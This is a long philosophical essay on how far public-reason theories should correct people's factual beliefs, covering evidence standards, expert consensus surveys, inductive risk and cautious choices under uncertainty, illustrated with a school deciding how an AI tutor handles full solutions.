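Find out, then allow them only if they help: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

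Finding out is worth up to 4. The parent should therefore do an evening's reading if it would settle the question and the burden of doing it counts as 1, but should not bother if settling the question would take a degree in statistics. Awkwardly, an evening's reading is a greater burden for a parent who works nights or reads slowly. If that parent's party may know less as a result, the evidence standard corrects the fewest mistakes for the people with the least time and education.

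Gaus argued that even perfectly rational people with full information would not end up agreeing, because what they are justified in believing later depends on what they believed at the start and on the order in which they revise it. Baccarini doubts this, citing Keith Lehrer's argument that people can converge if they interact often enough and give each other's opinions at least some weight. Gaus's argument also has little force when the correction concerns a single question of fact. For example, parties who all know that full solutions help will agree on that, whatever they believed before.

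The better argument against full information is that if only an omniscient version of you could follow the reasons for a rule, we have justified the rule to that version and not to you. Richard Arneson rejects this. He thinks it is enough for me to say that I am treating you according to principles you would accept if you were fully rational. Arneson may be right that this does you no wrong when I have the facts straight. But someone who was sincerely mistaken about the facts would say the same thing, and you could not tell us apart unless we gave you reasons you were able to check.

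### Which information a person must seek

Tyndal objects that Gaus writes about reasoning when what matters is new information. The engineer is no better at logic than the other walkers but has carried out a study. Twenty minutes on WebMD are useful because of the information on the site. Gaus limits how much reasoning we can expect of a person but never says which information they should look for.

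Requiring people to have a respectable amount of information would not help, because someone who has spent six hours reading Wikipedia may still have missed the voicemail saying that their father is in hospital. We also cannot require people to consider everything they have access to, since anyone with an internet connection has access to more than they could ever read. Restricting the requirement to relevant facts would mean the walker need not learn about goat herding, but might still have to study civil engineering. A person could also make a reasonable effort to learn the facts and still miss the one that mattered.

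Tyndal therefore proposes a criterion. A person is responsible for acquiring a piece of information only if they are aware of facing a decision that it bears on, and at least one of these conditions holds:

- Their society or profession expects people in their position to have it. This covers Susan's failure to hire an inspector. It may also cover the doctor, if the danger of oxygen was in the latest issue of a journal that all doctors were expected to read.
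- They have learned from a generally reliable source how to get it. If the inspector had advised Susan to order the environmental report, she should have ordered it.
- They have taken on a commitment that requires it. A husband who agrees to manage the family's finances has to know when the bills are due.
- The decision is exceptionally important and there is time for a thorough investigation, as when someone is thinking of putting their life savings into an unproven investment.

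The criterion gives sensible answers about Susan's two houses, and Tyndal offers it only as a sketch, but its requirement of awareness seems too strong. It excuses a husband who has forgotten that there is a phone bill, because he is not aware of having to decide whether to pay it. Yet Tyndal's own discussion implies that his promise obliges him to keep track. People could also escape responsibility by taking care not to notice that a question arises. The last condition applies to information we can "reasonably" expect someone to obtain, which brings back some of the vagueness Tyndal wanted to remove.

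Tyndal's question also differs slightly from the one a theorist of hypothetical agreement faces. Tyndal asks when we may criticise someone for not finding something out, but people also learn things because others tell them. Eric Mack argued against Gaus that you can give someone a reason they did not have before by drawing their attention to something new. If the school sent every parent a clear page about the relevant studies, we could reasonably expect parents to take the studies into account, even parents who had no responsibility to search for them. A school that wants to justify a rule on the evidence standard can therefore put the evidence within parents' reach.

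### The charge of authoritarianism

Tyndal calls it authoritarian to demand that someone follow a principle they do not and cannot rationally endorse. A demand can therefore be authoritarian if it rests on a mistake about what the person should have known. For example, if you had no responsibility to attend a public lecture, I can't insist that you act on what the lecturer said.

Gaus saw moderate idealization as a way to avoid authoritarianism. He argued that if I appeal to reasons you already have, I am asking you to live as you would see fit if you used your own reason adequately, not as I see fit. Baccarini points out that people may not take it that way. Religious communities, for instance, can feel insulted when outsiders tell them what follows from their own faith. As a safeguard, Gaus held that I may overrule your view of your own reasons only if my case is beyond reasonable doubt,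 and he thought it rarely would be on complex moral questions. Baccarini observes that this nearly returns us to asking for people's actual assent, which idealization was meant to replace.

Vallier's *In Defense of Idealization in Public Reason* answers the charge with two conditions. The standards of reasoning and information must rest on commitments that the large majority of people already hold, and nobody may use those standards to credit people with reasons too far from their actual commitments. The first condition is easy to meet for simple facts, since almost everyone already thinks you should read a medicine's label before taking it. The second may not always be possible to meet, because one small fact can reverse a person's view of a policy they have supported for years.

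Critics think that no level of idealization is acceptable. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Public Reason and Idealization*, Jason Brennan argues that even Gaus's mild version imposes policies on most people without responding to the reasons they actually have. He quotes Jonathan Quong, who argues that if we idealize people very little, we may be unable to justify even rules against racial discrimination to everyone, but if we idealize them a lot, we might as well say that our principles are true and that anyone who disagrees is wrong.

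The charge seems weak when a person would accept the correction if shown the evidence, as most people would if shown the label on a medicine. It is much stronger when the person has seen the same evidence as the theorist and still disagrees. The theorist then has to claim that the person has reasoned badly, but on a disputed question the person may only have reasoned differently.

### A parent judges the tutor

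Suppose that Ruth, a parent at the school, opposes full solutions because her elder son used to copy answers from the back of the textbook and then failed his exam. This gives her some reason for her view, but one boy is not much evidence. She also knows that he had stopped going to lessons, which is a defeater as accessible to her as her original reason. The school has also sent parents a letter about a trial in which pupils who used full solutions did slightly better the following term. Ruth meets Tyndal's criterion for being responsible for the letter's contents, because she knows that the school is consulting parents, and schools expect parents to read such letters. Her party might end up with a credence of 0.6 that full solutions help.

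The letter also says where to find the full report, which is eighty pages long. Since a generally reliable source has told Ruth how to get it, Tyndal's criterion seems to make her responsible for any important fact in it. That is surely too demanding. Vallier gives a better answer here because he considers the effort of processing information, so Ruth doesn't have to read the report.

Ruth's neighbour, a statistician, could read the trial's report in an hour. An appendix shows that the pupils who chose to use full solutions were already ahead before the trial began, so the trial is weak evidence that the solutions helped. The party representing the neighbour has a credence of 0.4. Ruth and her neighbour want the same things for their children and neither has reasoned badly, but their corrected selves still disagree about the facts.

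Gaus has a partial answer to this. He required only that a rule not conflict too deeply with anyone's convictions, not that it be the best one from everyone's point of view. Ruth's party might prefer full solutions on request and her neighbour's might prefer none at all, but both could accept hints first. The neighbour could also tell Ruth about the appendix. Once Ruth has heard about it from someone she trusts, her party has to take it into account too.

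### When most of the sources are bad

Ruth was lucky to have her letter and her neighbour. *Scientific Facts in the Space of Public Reason*, a dissertation, argues that Gaus and Vallier developed their models before social media and echo chambers had done so much damage to the information people receive. It concludes that neither model can justify an acceptable vaccination policy in those conditions.

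A careful parent might check five websites and find that each reports that a vaccine is dangerous. Suppose the parent started with a credence of 0.2 that it is dangerous (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks each report is twice as likely if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, so five reports raise them to 32 to 4, a credence of about 0.89. If four of the sites copied the fifth, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 4, a credence of about 0.33. But if the sites have reworded the story and hidden its source, the parent can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer.

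If the parent has read in several places that a health agency hides evidence of harm, they may have no reason to trust its reassurance, even if it is as easy to find as the websites. On Gaus's view, the reassurance then gives them no reason to change their mind. Twenty minutes online will help only if the parent finds a good site and can recognise it as one. Tyndal's criterion does not solve the problem either, because he allows that a community's own standards may partly determine which sources count as reliable, and the parent's community may rely on these websites.

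One response is that a moderately idealized person would not hold such beliefs. Erraticus leans towards saying this about followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but concedes that it would then be doubtful whether the idealized public represents the real one. It is also hard to say what the misled parent has failed to do. Most parents who accept vaccines have not studied the trials. They trust their doctor, and they are lucky that their doctor is right. If we require the misled parent to work out that their sources are unreliable, we ask much more of them than of parents whose beliefs happen to be true.

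The alternative is to accept that the parent's belief is reasonable given the evidence they can reach, and that we have not justified the vaccination rule to them. This position is consistent, but it lets anyone who floods a community with convincing falsehoods change which rules its members have reason to accept. Better evidence will not undo this if people have also learned to distrust whoever sends it. The dissertation's remedy is to defer to expert consensus, but a theorist who does that no longer relies only on reasons the parent could come to see.

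## Correcting beliefs to what experts agree on

A parent who has read five anti-vaccine websites can reason well and still conclude that a safe vaccine is dangerous. Under the consensus standard, the party representing this parent instead believes whatever the relevant experts agree on, even if nothing available to the real parent would have led to that belief.

Most of us already form many of our beliefs by relying on experts. Hardly anyone who takes an antibiotic has read the trials. Expert agreement also has practical advantages as a standard. Ruth and her neighbour, whose corrected selves disagreed about the school's trial, would end up with the same belief. We can also ask education researchers what they think about full solutions, even though we can't look up the truth.

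### Rawls's rule

The best-known version of this idea comes from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, the parties behind the veil of ignorance still know the established findings of science. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wanted actual judges, legislators and voters to decide basic questions of justice using principles that people of different faiths could accept. But choosing a policy also requires facts. A school committed to equal opportunity, for example, still needs to know whether giving full solutions helps pupils who have nobody at home to ask. According to Badano's *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* (2025), Rawls allowed appeals for such facts to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial".

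Karin Jønch-Clausen and Klemens Kappel found two gaps in Rawls's rule in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016). First, Rawls does not explain when a scientific conclusion counts as controversial. Evolution is controversial among some school boards but not among biologists, so whether the rule admits it depends on whose disagreement we count. Second, he does not explain why science deserves its privileged status. Under the rule, people who trust scripture about the age of the earth should leave that belief out of political argument, and on Rawls's own theory we owe them a justification.

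Holst (2014), in *Expertise and Democracy*, summarizes an earlier version of Jønch-Clausen and Kappel's argument, which considers several justifications Rawls might have given for holding public argument to scientific standards. Public argument might need these standards to reach definite answers, or so that people can follow one another's reasoning. Accepting the standards might be part of being a reasonable person, or part of the shared culture of a democracy. Or perhaps nobody can reasonably dispute them. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel rejected all of these justifications, partly because Rawls calls people reasonable mainly for being willing to cooperate with others on fair terms, and a creationist may be as willing to do that as a biologist.

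Other philosophers have tried to supply what Rawls left out. Gabriele Badano and Matteo Bonotti argue in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* that people with very different outlooks can accept the standards by which scientists judge a theory, such as accuracy and consistency. Bellolio (2019) borrows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea, in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, that scientific reasoning is an improved form of everyday reasoning. For example, a cook who changes one ingredient at a time to find out what spoiled the soup is running a simple experiment.

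These arguments give people a reason to accept the methods of science. They give a weaker reason to accept its conclusions, because very few people can follow the steps from a climate model's equations to its forecast, even if those steps resemble the ones used in cooking. Kappel's later argument, as Badano reports it, is that scientific institutions have proved to be the most reliable sources of knowledge we have. This argument suits conclusions better, because people can accept that an institution is reliable without understanding its work.

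### Science as public reason, and a narrower filter

Kappel (2021), in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, replaces Rawls's vague condition with a more exact one, called *Science as Public Reason*. A factual claim that matters for policy is part of public reason if and only if the scientific experts in the relevant, well-functioning institutions agree on it. Only these experts' disagreement counts, so biologists' agreement makes evolution admissible even if a school board rejects it.

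The words "if and only if" mean that agreement among experts is enough to admit a claim, but also that a claim without agreement is excluded, however strong the evidence for it. In the story of the lorries and the larger bridge, the strain gauges had produced odd readings since the engineers last met. The one in five chance of collapse would not count until the engineers had discussed those readings and agreed on what they meant. Kappel's view is meant for facts that are not in plain view, so it would not stop anyone from mentioning a crack in the roadway. It would apply to the strain gauge readings, though, because the gauges are there to detect what nobody can see.

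*Scientific Facts in the Space of Public Reason*, the dissertation on vaccine policy, uses expert agreement more sparingly. It keeps the evidence standard and adds an *exclusion principle*, which sets aside only beliefs that contradict an expert consensus in a mature science. A claim can still count without a consensus behind it. Ruth and her neighbour could keep their different credences, because researchers have not agreed about the tutor and the study of AI tutors is hardly a mature science. The principle would exclude the misled parent's belief about the vaccine.

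The dissertation defends the principle partly on the grounds that it leads to better policy and fits better with our intuitions about which policies are legitimate. That argument works only if the experts are usually right, so a defender of the truth standard could reply that the results are better because the corrected beliefs are usually true. The principle is also incomplete. The misled parent began with a credence of 0.2 that the vaccine was dangerous and reached 0.89 after reading the websites. If we remove the websites' influence, the party goes back to 0.2, and plenty of parents would refuse a vaccine that they thought had a one in five chance of being dangerous. To get a party that accepts vaccination, we have to replace the parent's belief with the experts', which is more than setting a belief aside.

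### How much agreement is enough

Correcting beliefs to expert consensus requires a definition of consensus. The philosopher of science Peter Vickers (2022) argues in *What is future-proof science?* that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. He gave as examples, in a piece for Oxford University Press (2022), that the Sun is a star, that the continents drift, and that the school textbook account of human respiration is right.

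Vickers wants us to count opinions and ignore the evidence behind them. *Second level evidence for future-proof science* recounts his reason, which is that the evidence for a major claim is too large, and spread over too many specialities, for any one scientist to master. Even someone who spent years trying would see it from one possibly biased point of view. An eminent biologist who wants to know whether a claim about the climate is secure is therefore in much the same position as Ruth.

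The condition about diversity matters as much as the percentage. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll of American geologists in 1940 might have found a near-consensus against an idea that geologists now accept. Agreement is not strong evidence if the people who agree simply got the view from one another, as four of the parent's five websites had.

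Scientific institutions can also produce agreement by suppressing dissent. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes the weight of evidence for a theory from the state of opinion about it, and warns that gatekeepers sometimes use the existing consensus to judge whether new evidence is plausible. If a journal editor rejects every paper that contradicts the accepted view, the journal will contain no dissent, and the view can become an orthodoxy that is unable to change.

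The historical record Vickers cites is the best answer to this worry, since orthodoxies of that kind should have produced some well-known failures. But the record is hard to check. Nobody polled physicists in 1880 on whether light travels through an ether, so a historian has to guess how many would have called it a fact, and makes that guess already knowing it was false.

### Polling the world's scientists

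Researchers can find out what today's scientists agree on by asking them. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey from June 2023 in which coordinators emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, usually their own colleagues. Each scientist saw one statement, that a virus causes COVID-19 and that science has established this "beyond reasonable doubt", and chose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Answering took about ten seconds. The survey received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9%. The rate was about 25% for a leading survey on climate change and about 15% for one on the origin of COVID-19, which had only 168 participants.

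Of those who replied, 93.2% agreed, which is below Vickers's threshold of 95% even though the claim is about as secure as any in recent medicine. Including scientists from other fields does not seem to explain the shortfall, because 93.5% of the physicists agreed. Some people may have chosen "neutral" to avoid answering, and some may think that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant said that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses help to cause it.

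Wording made a large difference at CONICET, Argentina's main public research body. Only 78% of the scientists who replied from there agreed with the original statement. Six months later, Vickers and colleagues tried a Spanish sentence saying roughly that scientific evidence shows us that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 143 people who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. It is unlikely that a fifth of the scientists had changed their minds about the science in that time. Those who had not agreed at first had probably objected to the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", or read more into it because the invitation came from a philosopher.

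The percentage also depends on how one counts. An analyst can include or drop the neutral answers, and can give "strongly agree" the same weight as "agree" or twice as much, so the same replies have four possible scores. Vickers and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a fixed score. They would use the result for the virus as a baseline and count a later statement as a solid consensus if it scores about as high under the same method. This is sensible, but it undermines the idea that a theorist can identify the corrected beliefs by checking whether a percentage is above a fixed threshold.

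Large surveys are useful for showing how little a long list of dissenters proves. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that opposes evolutionary theory, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from people it counts as scientists, including engineers and surgeons. By a definition that broad, there are at least ten million scientists in the world, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. Five hundred dissenting specialists in a small field would be much stronger evidence that experts disagree.

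Linköping University (2025) reports a common criticism of the survey, that science is about truth and not about what the majority thinks. Harald Wiltsche, who coordinated the survey there, answers that this misses the point. His answer seems right as a defence of the survey, since measuring opinion doesn't require claiming that opinion makes anything true. But the criticism is more serious when someone uses the result to correct other people's beliefs.

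There is a further problem in turning agreement into belief. A party needs a credence, and the share of experts who agree with a claim is not one. Suppose that each of 100 engineers thinks there is a 15% chance that the larger bridge will collapse under lorries. If someone asks whether it will hold, all 100 say yes. Using the earlier values, with 10 for an open bridge and −100 for a collapse, a party who shares the engineers' credence gets:

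Open the bridge to lorries: (0.85 × 10) + (0.15 × −100) = −6.5

The party refuses to open the bridge, but would have opened it if told only that the engineers unanimously expect it to hold. So a consensus standard needs to account for how confident the experts are as well as how many of them agree, and a survey that asks whether they agree with a single sentence gives only a rough idea of their confidence.

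### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A claim can guide a whole field even though no one has established it. For years, many theoretical computer scientists relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem can be pictured as a row of n switches and a list of conditions, each of which mentions up to three switches. One condition might require that switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition.

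Trying all the settings of n switches takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about a thousand for ten switches and about a million for twenty. Researchers found better methods, but their worst-case running time still grew exponentially. The hypothesis was that this is true of every possible method. It was useful because researchers could prove that if it holds, many other problems are hard too.

In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The theorems that assumed the hypothesis are still correct, because they are conditional on it, but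 they no longer give a reason to think that the other problems are hard.

Whether the consensus standard would have misled a party in September 2026 depends on whether it tracks what experts relied on in their work or what they regarded as established. Experts relied on the hypothesis, so by the first measure the party would have believed it and been wrong. By the second, the party would not have believed it outright, because nobody had proved it. It was called a hypothesis, and careful authors stated their theorems as conditional on it. For the same reason, the case does not refute Vickers, who counts only claims that scientists are willing to state as facts without hedging.

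The consensus standard therefore has to use what experts would assert, not what they assume to get on with their research. This makes it much safer but much less useful. For example, a school wants to know about AI tutors now, when researchers have working assumptions about how pupils learn from worked answers but few findings that 95% of them would call facts. Under the strict test, the party would get no belief from the experts about most of what the school needs to decide. This leaves open which principles could be agreed anyway.

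### Bellolio's duty to justify the facts

Even when experts agree on an established finding, some people will reject it, and a theorist who corrects their beliefs must be able to justify the correction to them. Political philosophers have often assumed that this poses no problem. Harry Brighouse argued that we may rely on disputed factual claims in ways that we may not rely on disputed moral ones, because changing your mind about a fact does not change who you are. Others assume that factual disputes are easy to settle because there are experts on bridges and diseases but none on the good life.

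In *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, Bellolio (2025) rejects both assumptions. He gives three arguments that people who impose a rule on others owe them a justification of its factual premises as well as its moral ones.

The *Inseparability Argument* is that facts and values are bound together. Christian faith, for example, depends on a historical claim, and Saint Paul wrote that it is in vain without the resurrection. People also tend to accept the facts that suit their outlook. In the United States, a person's view of climate change has become a sign of political membership, like their views on guns and abortion. If the argument is right, correcting someone's beliefs about the climate can make them lose much more than an opinion, and minimal idealization changes more of the person than it was meant to. But the argument does not cover every fact, since Lonnie could learn that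 milk is bad for dehydration without losing friends.

According to the *Equivalence of Public Reasons Argument*, facts and values both determine what we decide, even where they can be separated. Bellolio borrows an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For centuries the Catholic Church supported its claim to rule over western Europe with a decree in which the emperor Constantine had supposedly granted that power to the popes. The claim needed a moral premise, that people should respect ancient decrees, and a factual one, that Constantine had issued this decree. When scholars showed that the document was a forgery, the claim lost its support, although nobody had changed their mind about ancient decrees. A false factual premise can subject people to a rule as effectively as a bad moral one, so it seems arbitrary to demand a justification for only one of them. This argument applies well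 to the tutor, because pupils, parents and teachers disagree much more about the effect of full solutions than about what they want for the pupils.

The *Argument from Epistemic Pluralism* challenges the idea that we can settle factual disputes by asking the experts. People disagree about whom to trust, and Bellolio denies that those who trust the wrong sources must be unreasonable. He draws on the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that conservatives who reject the expert view of global warming or evolution reason no worse than liberals who accept it. Both defer to people they think are knowledgeable and well disposed towards them. The liberals are "epistemically luckier" on these subjects, but the people they trust may be wrong about others, such as nuclear power.

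Bellolio holds only that people who believe in creationism or think climate change is a hoax are entitled to a justification like everyone else, and he leaves open what would satisfy them. He does not conclude that schools should teach creationism or that policy must allow for the possibility of a hoax.

### The retreat to shared ground

When reasonable people disagree about religion, theorists of public reason tell them to set the disputed doctrines aside and argue from what they share. Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich think that reasonable disagreement about science should require the same. Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, recounts their example of Obamacare, the American health insurance law, whose regulations rest on mathematical models that very few people understand. If everyone has to be able to accept the factual basis of a law on their own terms,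 this fairly ordinary health policy can't be justified, and neither can a great many others. The result is a strongly libertarian view on which governments can justify very little.

Reid thinks that limiting governments to what everyone understands would restrict them too much. Measures against COVID-19 depended on models and on evidence that changed from week to week, so a government under this limit would have had no effective way to respond. But he also objects to existing theories of public justification, which he thinks either require people to defer to experts rather uncritically or allow almost any factual claim. Most of us want something in between, where experts guide a decision without dictating it, and Reid doubts that these theories can define that middle position.

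The retreat also requires a neutral option. If people cannot agree on the facts behind a law, a libertarian can propose having no law, but an AI tutor has no equivalent. When a pupil asks for the full solution, the tutor will either give it or not, and if the rules don't cover the request, the tutor will follow its existing habits. Ruth and her neighbour could still look for a principle that does not depend on the disputed effect. Giving hints first nearly qualifies, but a parent who is certain that full solutions do great harm would not want the tutor to give them even after a hint.

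People may agree on more than their disputes suggest. Verasight's *A majority say policy decisions should be guided by scientific research* (2026) reports that 62% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in May 2026 agreed with using research findings in policy decisions, and only 10% disagreed. Many people are mistaken about what scientists think. NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports a survey in which 58% knew that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 20% thought that scientists disagree a lot. If someone already trusts scientists but has misjudged their opinion, even the evidence standard would allow us to correct them by telling them what scientists actually think. This gives them a reason they can see for themselves, without having to follow the climate models. It does nothing for people who know what scientists think and distrust them.

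### What the defenders of deference reply

Catriona McKinnon answers the hard case by narrowing what people can reasonably dispute. According to Bellolio, she holds that people cannot reasonably deny that the average global temperature rose over the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, or that human activity caused the rise. They can still reasonably disagree about how fast the seas will rise or what a carbon tax would do. Her reply is fairly persuasive because it is limited to specific, well-supported findings, but it doesn't establish a general duty to believe experts.

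Lawrence Torcello defends something like a general duty. He accepts that experts are sometimes wrong but says it is "never reasonable to disregard expert opinion in favor of non-expert". This is hard to fault as advice to someone who can tell which people are the experts. The misled parent could not tell, and thought the people who wrote the hostile websites were the experts. Torcello could still call the parent unreasonable, but the word would then mean only that they trusted the wrong people, not that they reasoned badly or acted in bad faith.

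Kappel replies by conceding that some minimally rational and well-informed people may not accept Science as Public Reason. He still insists on it because he thinks there are good philosophical grounds for it, and he calls this position *dogmatism*. He has a point that any theory of justification must start somewhere. Even the principle that we owe one another reasons we can all accept is not acceptable to everyone, and its defenders do not usually give it up for that reason.

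This concession weakens the case for hypothetical agreement, though. The agreement was supposed to have force because it expressed a person's own commitments. If a dissenter's party accepts a vaccination rule only because a theorist has given it beliefs that the dissenter rejects and has no reasons of their own to adopt, the agreement shows what would be good for the dissenter if the experts are right. That can be an excellent reason to have the rule, but a defender of the truth standard would give the same reason, treating the experts as the best available guide to the truth.

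### Deciding how much evidence is enough

So far, all sides in this argument have treated experts as people who supply facts. Most philosophers of science now think that experts cannot do this without also making value judgements. Their main argument concerns *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong when drawing a general conclusion from limited evidence. Because the evidence never guarantees the conclusion, a scientist must decide how much is enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision should depend on how bad the possible mistakes would be.

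The reasoning can be put as a small calculation. Suppose that education researchers must decide whether to announce that full solutions harm learning. If they announce it and are wrong, pupils lose useful help, at a cost F. If they keep quiet and the harm is real, pupils go on learning less, at a cost M. With a credence p that the harm is real, announcing it has the lower expected cost when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

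A researcher who thinks a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed harm should announce the harm at any credence above 0.75. Someone who thinks it is nine times as bad should wait until the credence is above 0.9. If both have read the same studies and correctly concluded that they support a credence of 0.8, the first will announce that full solutions are harmful and the second will say that nobody has shown it. A survey would record this as a disagreement among experts, and the consensus standard would leave the parties with no belief at all.

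It would help if the researchers just reported the 0.8 and let others decide what to do about it, but value judgements also affect how they arrive at the figure. Badano cites Heather Douglas's example of toxicologists who studied the effects of dioxins on rats. Many slides of rat liver showed only borderline signs of cancer, and the scientists had to classify them. Counting them as cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous, while counting them as healthy makes dioxins look safer. All toxicologists care about accuracy, but that did not settle how to classify the slides.

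The choice of statistical test can determine whether a difference counts as significant. In one study of staff in university science and engineering departments, the departments kept 41% of their women and 47.2% of their men over the study period. Researchers usually call such a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Under two standard tests, that probability is 4.7% (the chi-square test) and 5% (Fisher's test). Both are accurate enough for the purpose, but the chi-square test tends to give false alarms, while Fisher's tends to miss real differences. Robin Andreasen and Heather Doty, who reanalysed the data, concluded that whether it shows a disparity depends on which mistake one is more anxious to avoid.

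This is awkward for minimal idealization, which was supposed to correct people's factual beliefs without changing their values. If the experts' conclusion depends partly on how much they mind a false alarm, a party who adopts the conclusion also adopts that attitude without noticing. Badano draws a different lesson, which counts against Rawls's rule itself. Since scientists can hold different values, we should expect them to disagree often, and a rule that admits only uncontroversial science will exclude much good science.

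### Whose values should guide the experts

Badano's proposal applies to the scientists who advise governments. Their value judgements can tip a decision, so he thinks that they should follow public reason, as judges and legislators do. In practice they should make those judgements from a conception of justice that meets these conditions:

- It does not depend on any religion or complete philosophy of life. An adviser reviewing genetically modified crops should not count it against them that they offend the natural order, but may consider the risk that a few companies will come to control agricultural research.
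- It treats citizens as free and equal and society as a fair system of cooperation. Giving a disease less attention because it mainly kills gay men, as some accuse American researchers of doing in the first months of the AIDS epidemic, would violate this.
- It gives basic rights, liberties and opportunities priority over the general good.

The last condition settles the case of the university departments. Fair treatment at work is a matter of opportunity, while saving public money is part of the general good. Advisers reporting on the subject should therefore worry more about missing a real disparity and treat this one as significant.

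Researchers who are not acting as advisers may use other values, but should disclose them and share their data. Advisers can then trace how those values affected a study and work out what the results would have been under different ones. Badano leaves this task to advisers because laypeople could not do it. He asks advisers for only one version of the results, since a large body of research involves too many interdependent choices for anyone to work out the results of every combination.

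The main rival view is that scientists should use the public's values, perhaps identified through surveys or organised discussions. Badano objects that some of these values are bigoted or merely selfish. Defenders agree and propose to filter those out, but then legitimacy depends on the filter and the public's opinion adds little. People also disagree, so scientists would end up following the majority of a selected group. In *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy*, Smith (2024) also prefers an account based on public reason, and argues that existing proposals to use democratic values do not deal adequately with marginalized people.

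Minimal idealization seems instead to call for giving each party the facts as they would look under that party's own values. This is easy with a single credence, because the researchers can report 0.8 and each parent's party can compare it with the threshold that the parent's own concerns imply. When values have affected the classification of every slide or the design of every test, nobody can remove their influence separately for each parent. The best that experts can do then is report the credence and the few choices that affected it most.

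Badano's ordering puts opportunity first, which would give the school's advisers some guidance. Because learning is an opportunity and a free evening is not, they should worry more about overlooking a harm to learning than about sparing pupils some tedious homework. But if the tutor gives full solutions, a pupil who copies every answer may lose an opportunity, and if it refuses, a pupil with nobody at home to ask may lose one. The advisers would still have to decide which of these mistakes is worse, because the ordering doesn't rank one loss of opportunity against another.

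## Whether fully informed parties would ever choose the cautious option

People who can't tell which of two mistakes they are about to make often look for an option that limits the damage from both. Giving hints first does this in the tutoring example. The truth standard has trouble justifying such options, because parties who know the facts have no mistake to guard against.

### The miners and the three drugs

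Philosophers usually discuss the problem with a story about a mine. Water is rising, and 100 miners are in one of two shafts. You can block one shaft. If you block the one with the miners in it, they all survive. If you block the empty one, the water goes into the other shaft and they all drown. If you do nothing, both shafts partly flood and 10 miners die. Your evidence gives even odds on where the miners are, so the expected number of survivors is:

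Block either shaft: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50

Block neither: 90

Blocking neither shaft is the sensible choice unless you are more than 90% confident that the miners are in a particular one. But no party who knew where the miners were would choose it, because they would block the shaft the miners were in.

Donald Regan published a case with this structure in 1980. Derek Parfit introduced the miners in an unpublished 1988 manuscript, as Andrić (2013) notes in *The Case of the Miners*. Muñoz and Spencer use a version with 100 miners and even odds in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*. In Frank Jackson's 1991 medical version, a doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.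 She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows one of the others would be better.

Learning the facts afterwards does not change this judgement. Andrić compares the miners case with that of Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while doing his best to avoid both. When Oedipus learns that they were his parents, he concludes he acted wrongly. But a rescuer who blocks neither shaft and then learns that the miners were in shaft A can regret the 10 deaths and still think blocking neither was right. A rescuer who guessed correctly and saved everyone still took an irresponsible risk.

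The cases that made the truth standard attractive are more like Oedipus's. The person who drank petrol believing it was gin would take the choice back on learning the truth, and so would Fred on opening the empty box. In the mine case, the truth shows which option would have been best, but not that the cautious rescuer made a mistake.

### The tutor's payoffs

The choice about the tutor has the same structure once the three principles have scores. A *state of the world* is one complete way the unknown facts could turn out. The school faces two, one in which full solutions help pupils learn and one in which they harm learning. Suppose for simplicity that pupils, parents and teachers all value the principles in the same way. Hints first scores 8 in both states, because pupils who try a problem before seeing the answer get most of the benefit if full solutions help and avoid most of the damage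 if they harm.

| Principle | Score if full solutions help | Score if they harm | Expected score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions on request | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| No full solutions | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Hints first | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If a party has credence p that full solutions help, giving them on request has an expected score of 10p, and withholding them has an expected score of 10(1 − p). With these scores, hints first is best whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so Ruth's party, whose credence was 0.6, and her neighbour's, whose credence was 0.4, would both choose it. Parties who knew the truth would agree on full solutions if they help and on no full solutions if they don't. Hints first would be their second choice in either case.

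### Choosing one rule for many cases

Railton's fully informed adviser, who considers what would be best for an ignorant person, would not choose the cautious option in the mine case, because the adviser would want you to block the shaft the miners are in. The result changes if the parties must choose one rule for many disasters, and the rescuers who follow it will never know where the miners are. Suppose there are 100 such disasters, with the miners in the left-hand shaft in half of them. Always blocking the left-hand shaft saves 5,000 people out of 10,000, while the cautious rule of blocking neither shaft saves 9,000. Even parties who knew every miner's location would choose the cautious rule. They would prefer a rule of always blocking the same shaft only if the miners were in that shaft in more than 90 of the disasters.

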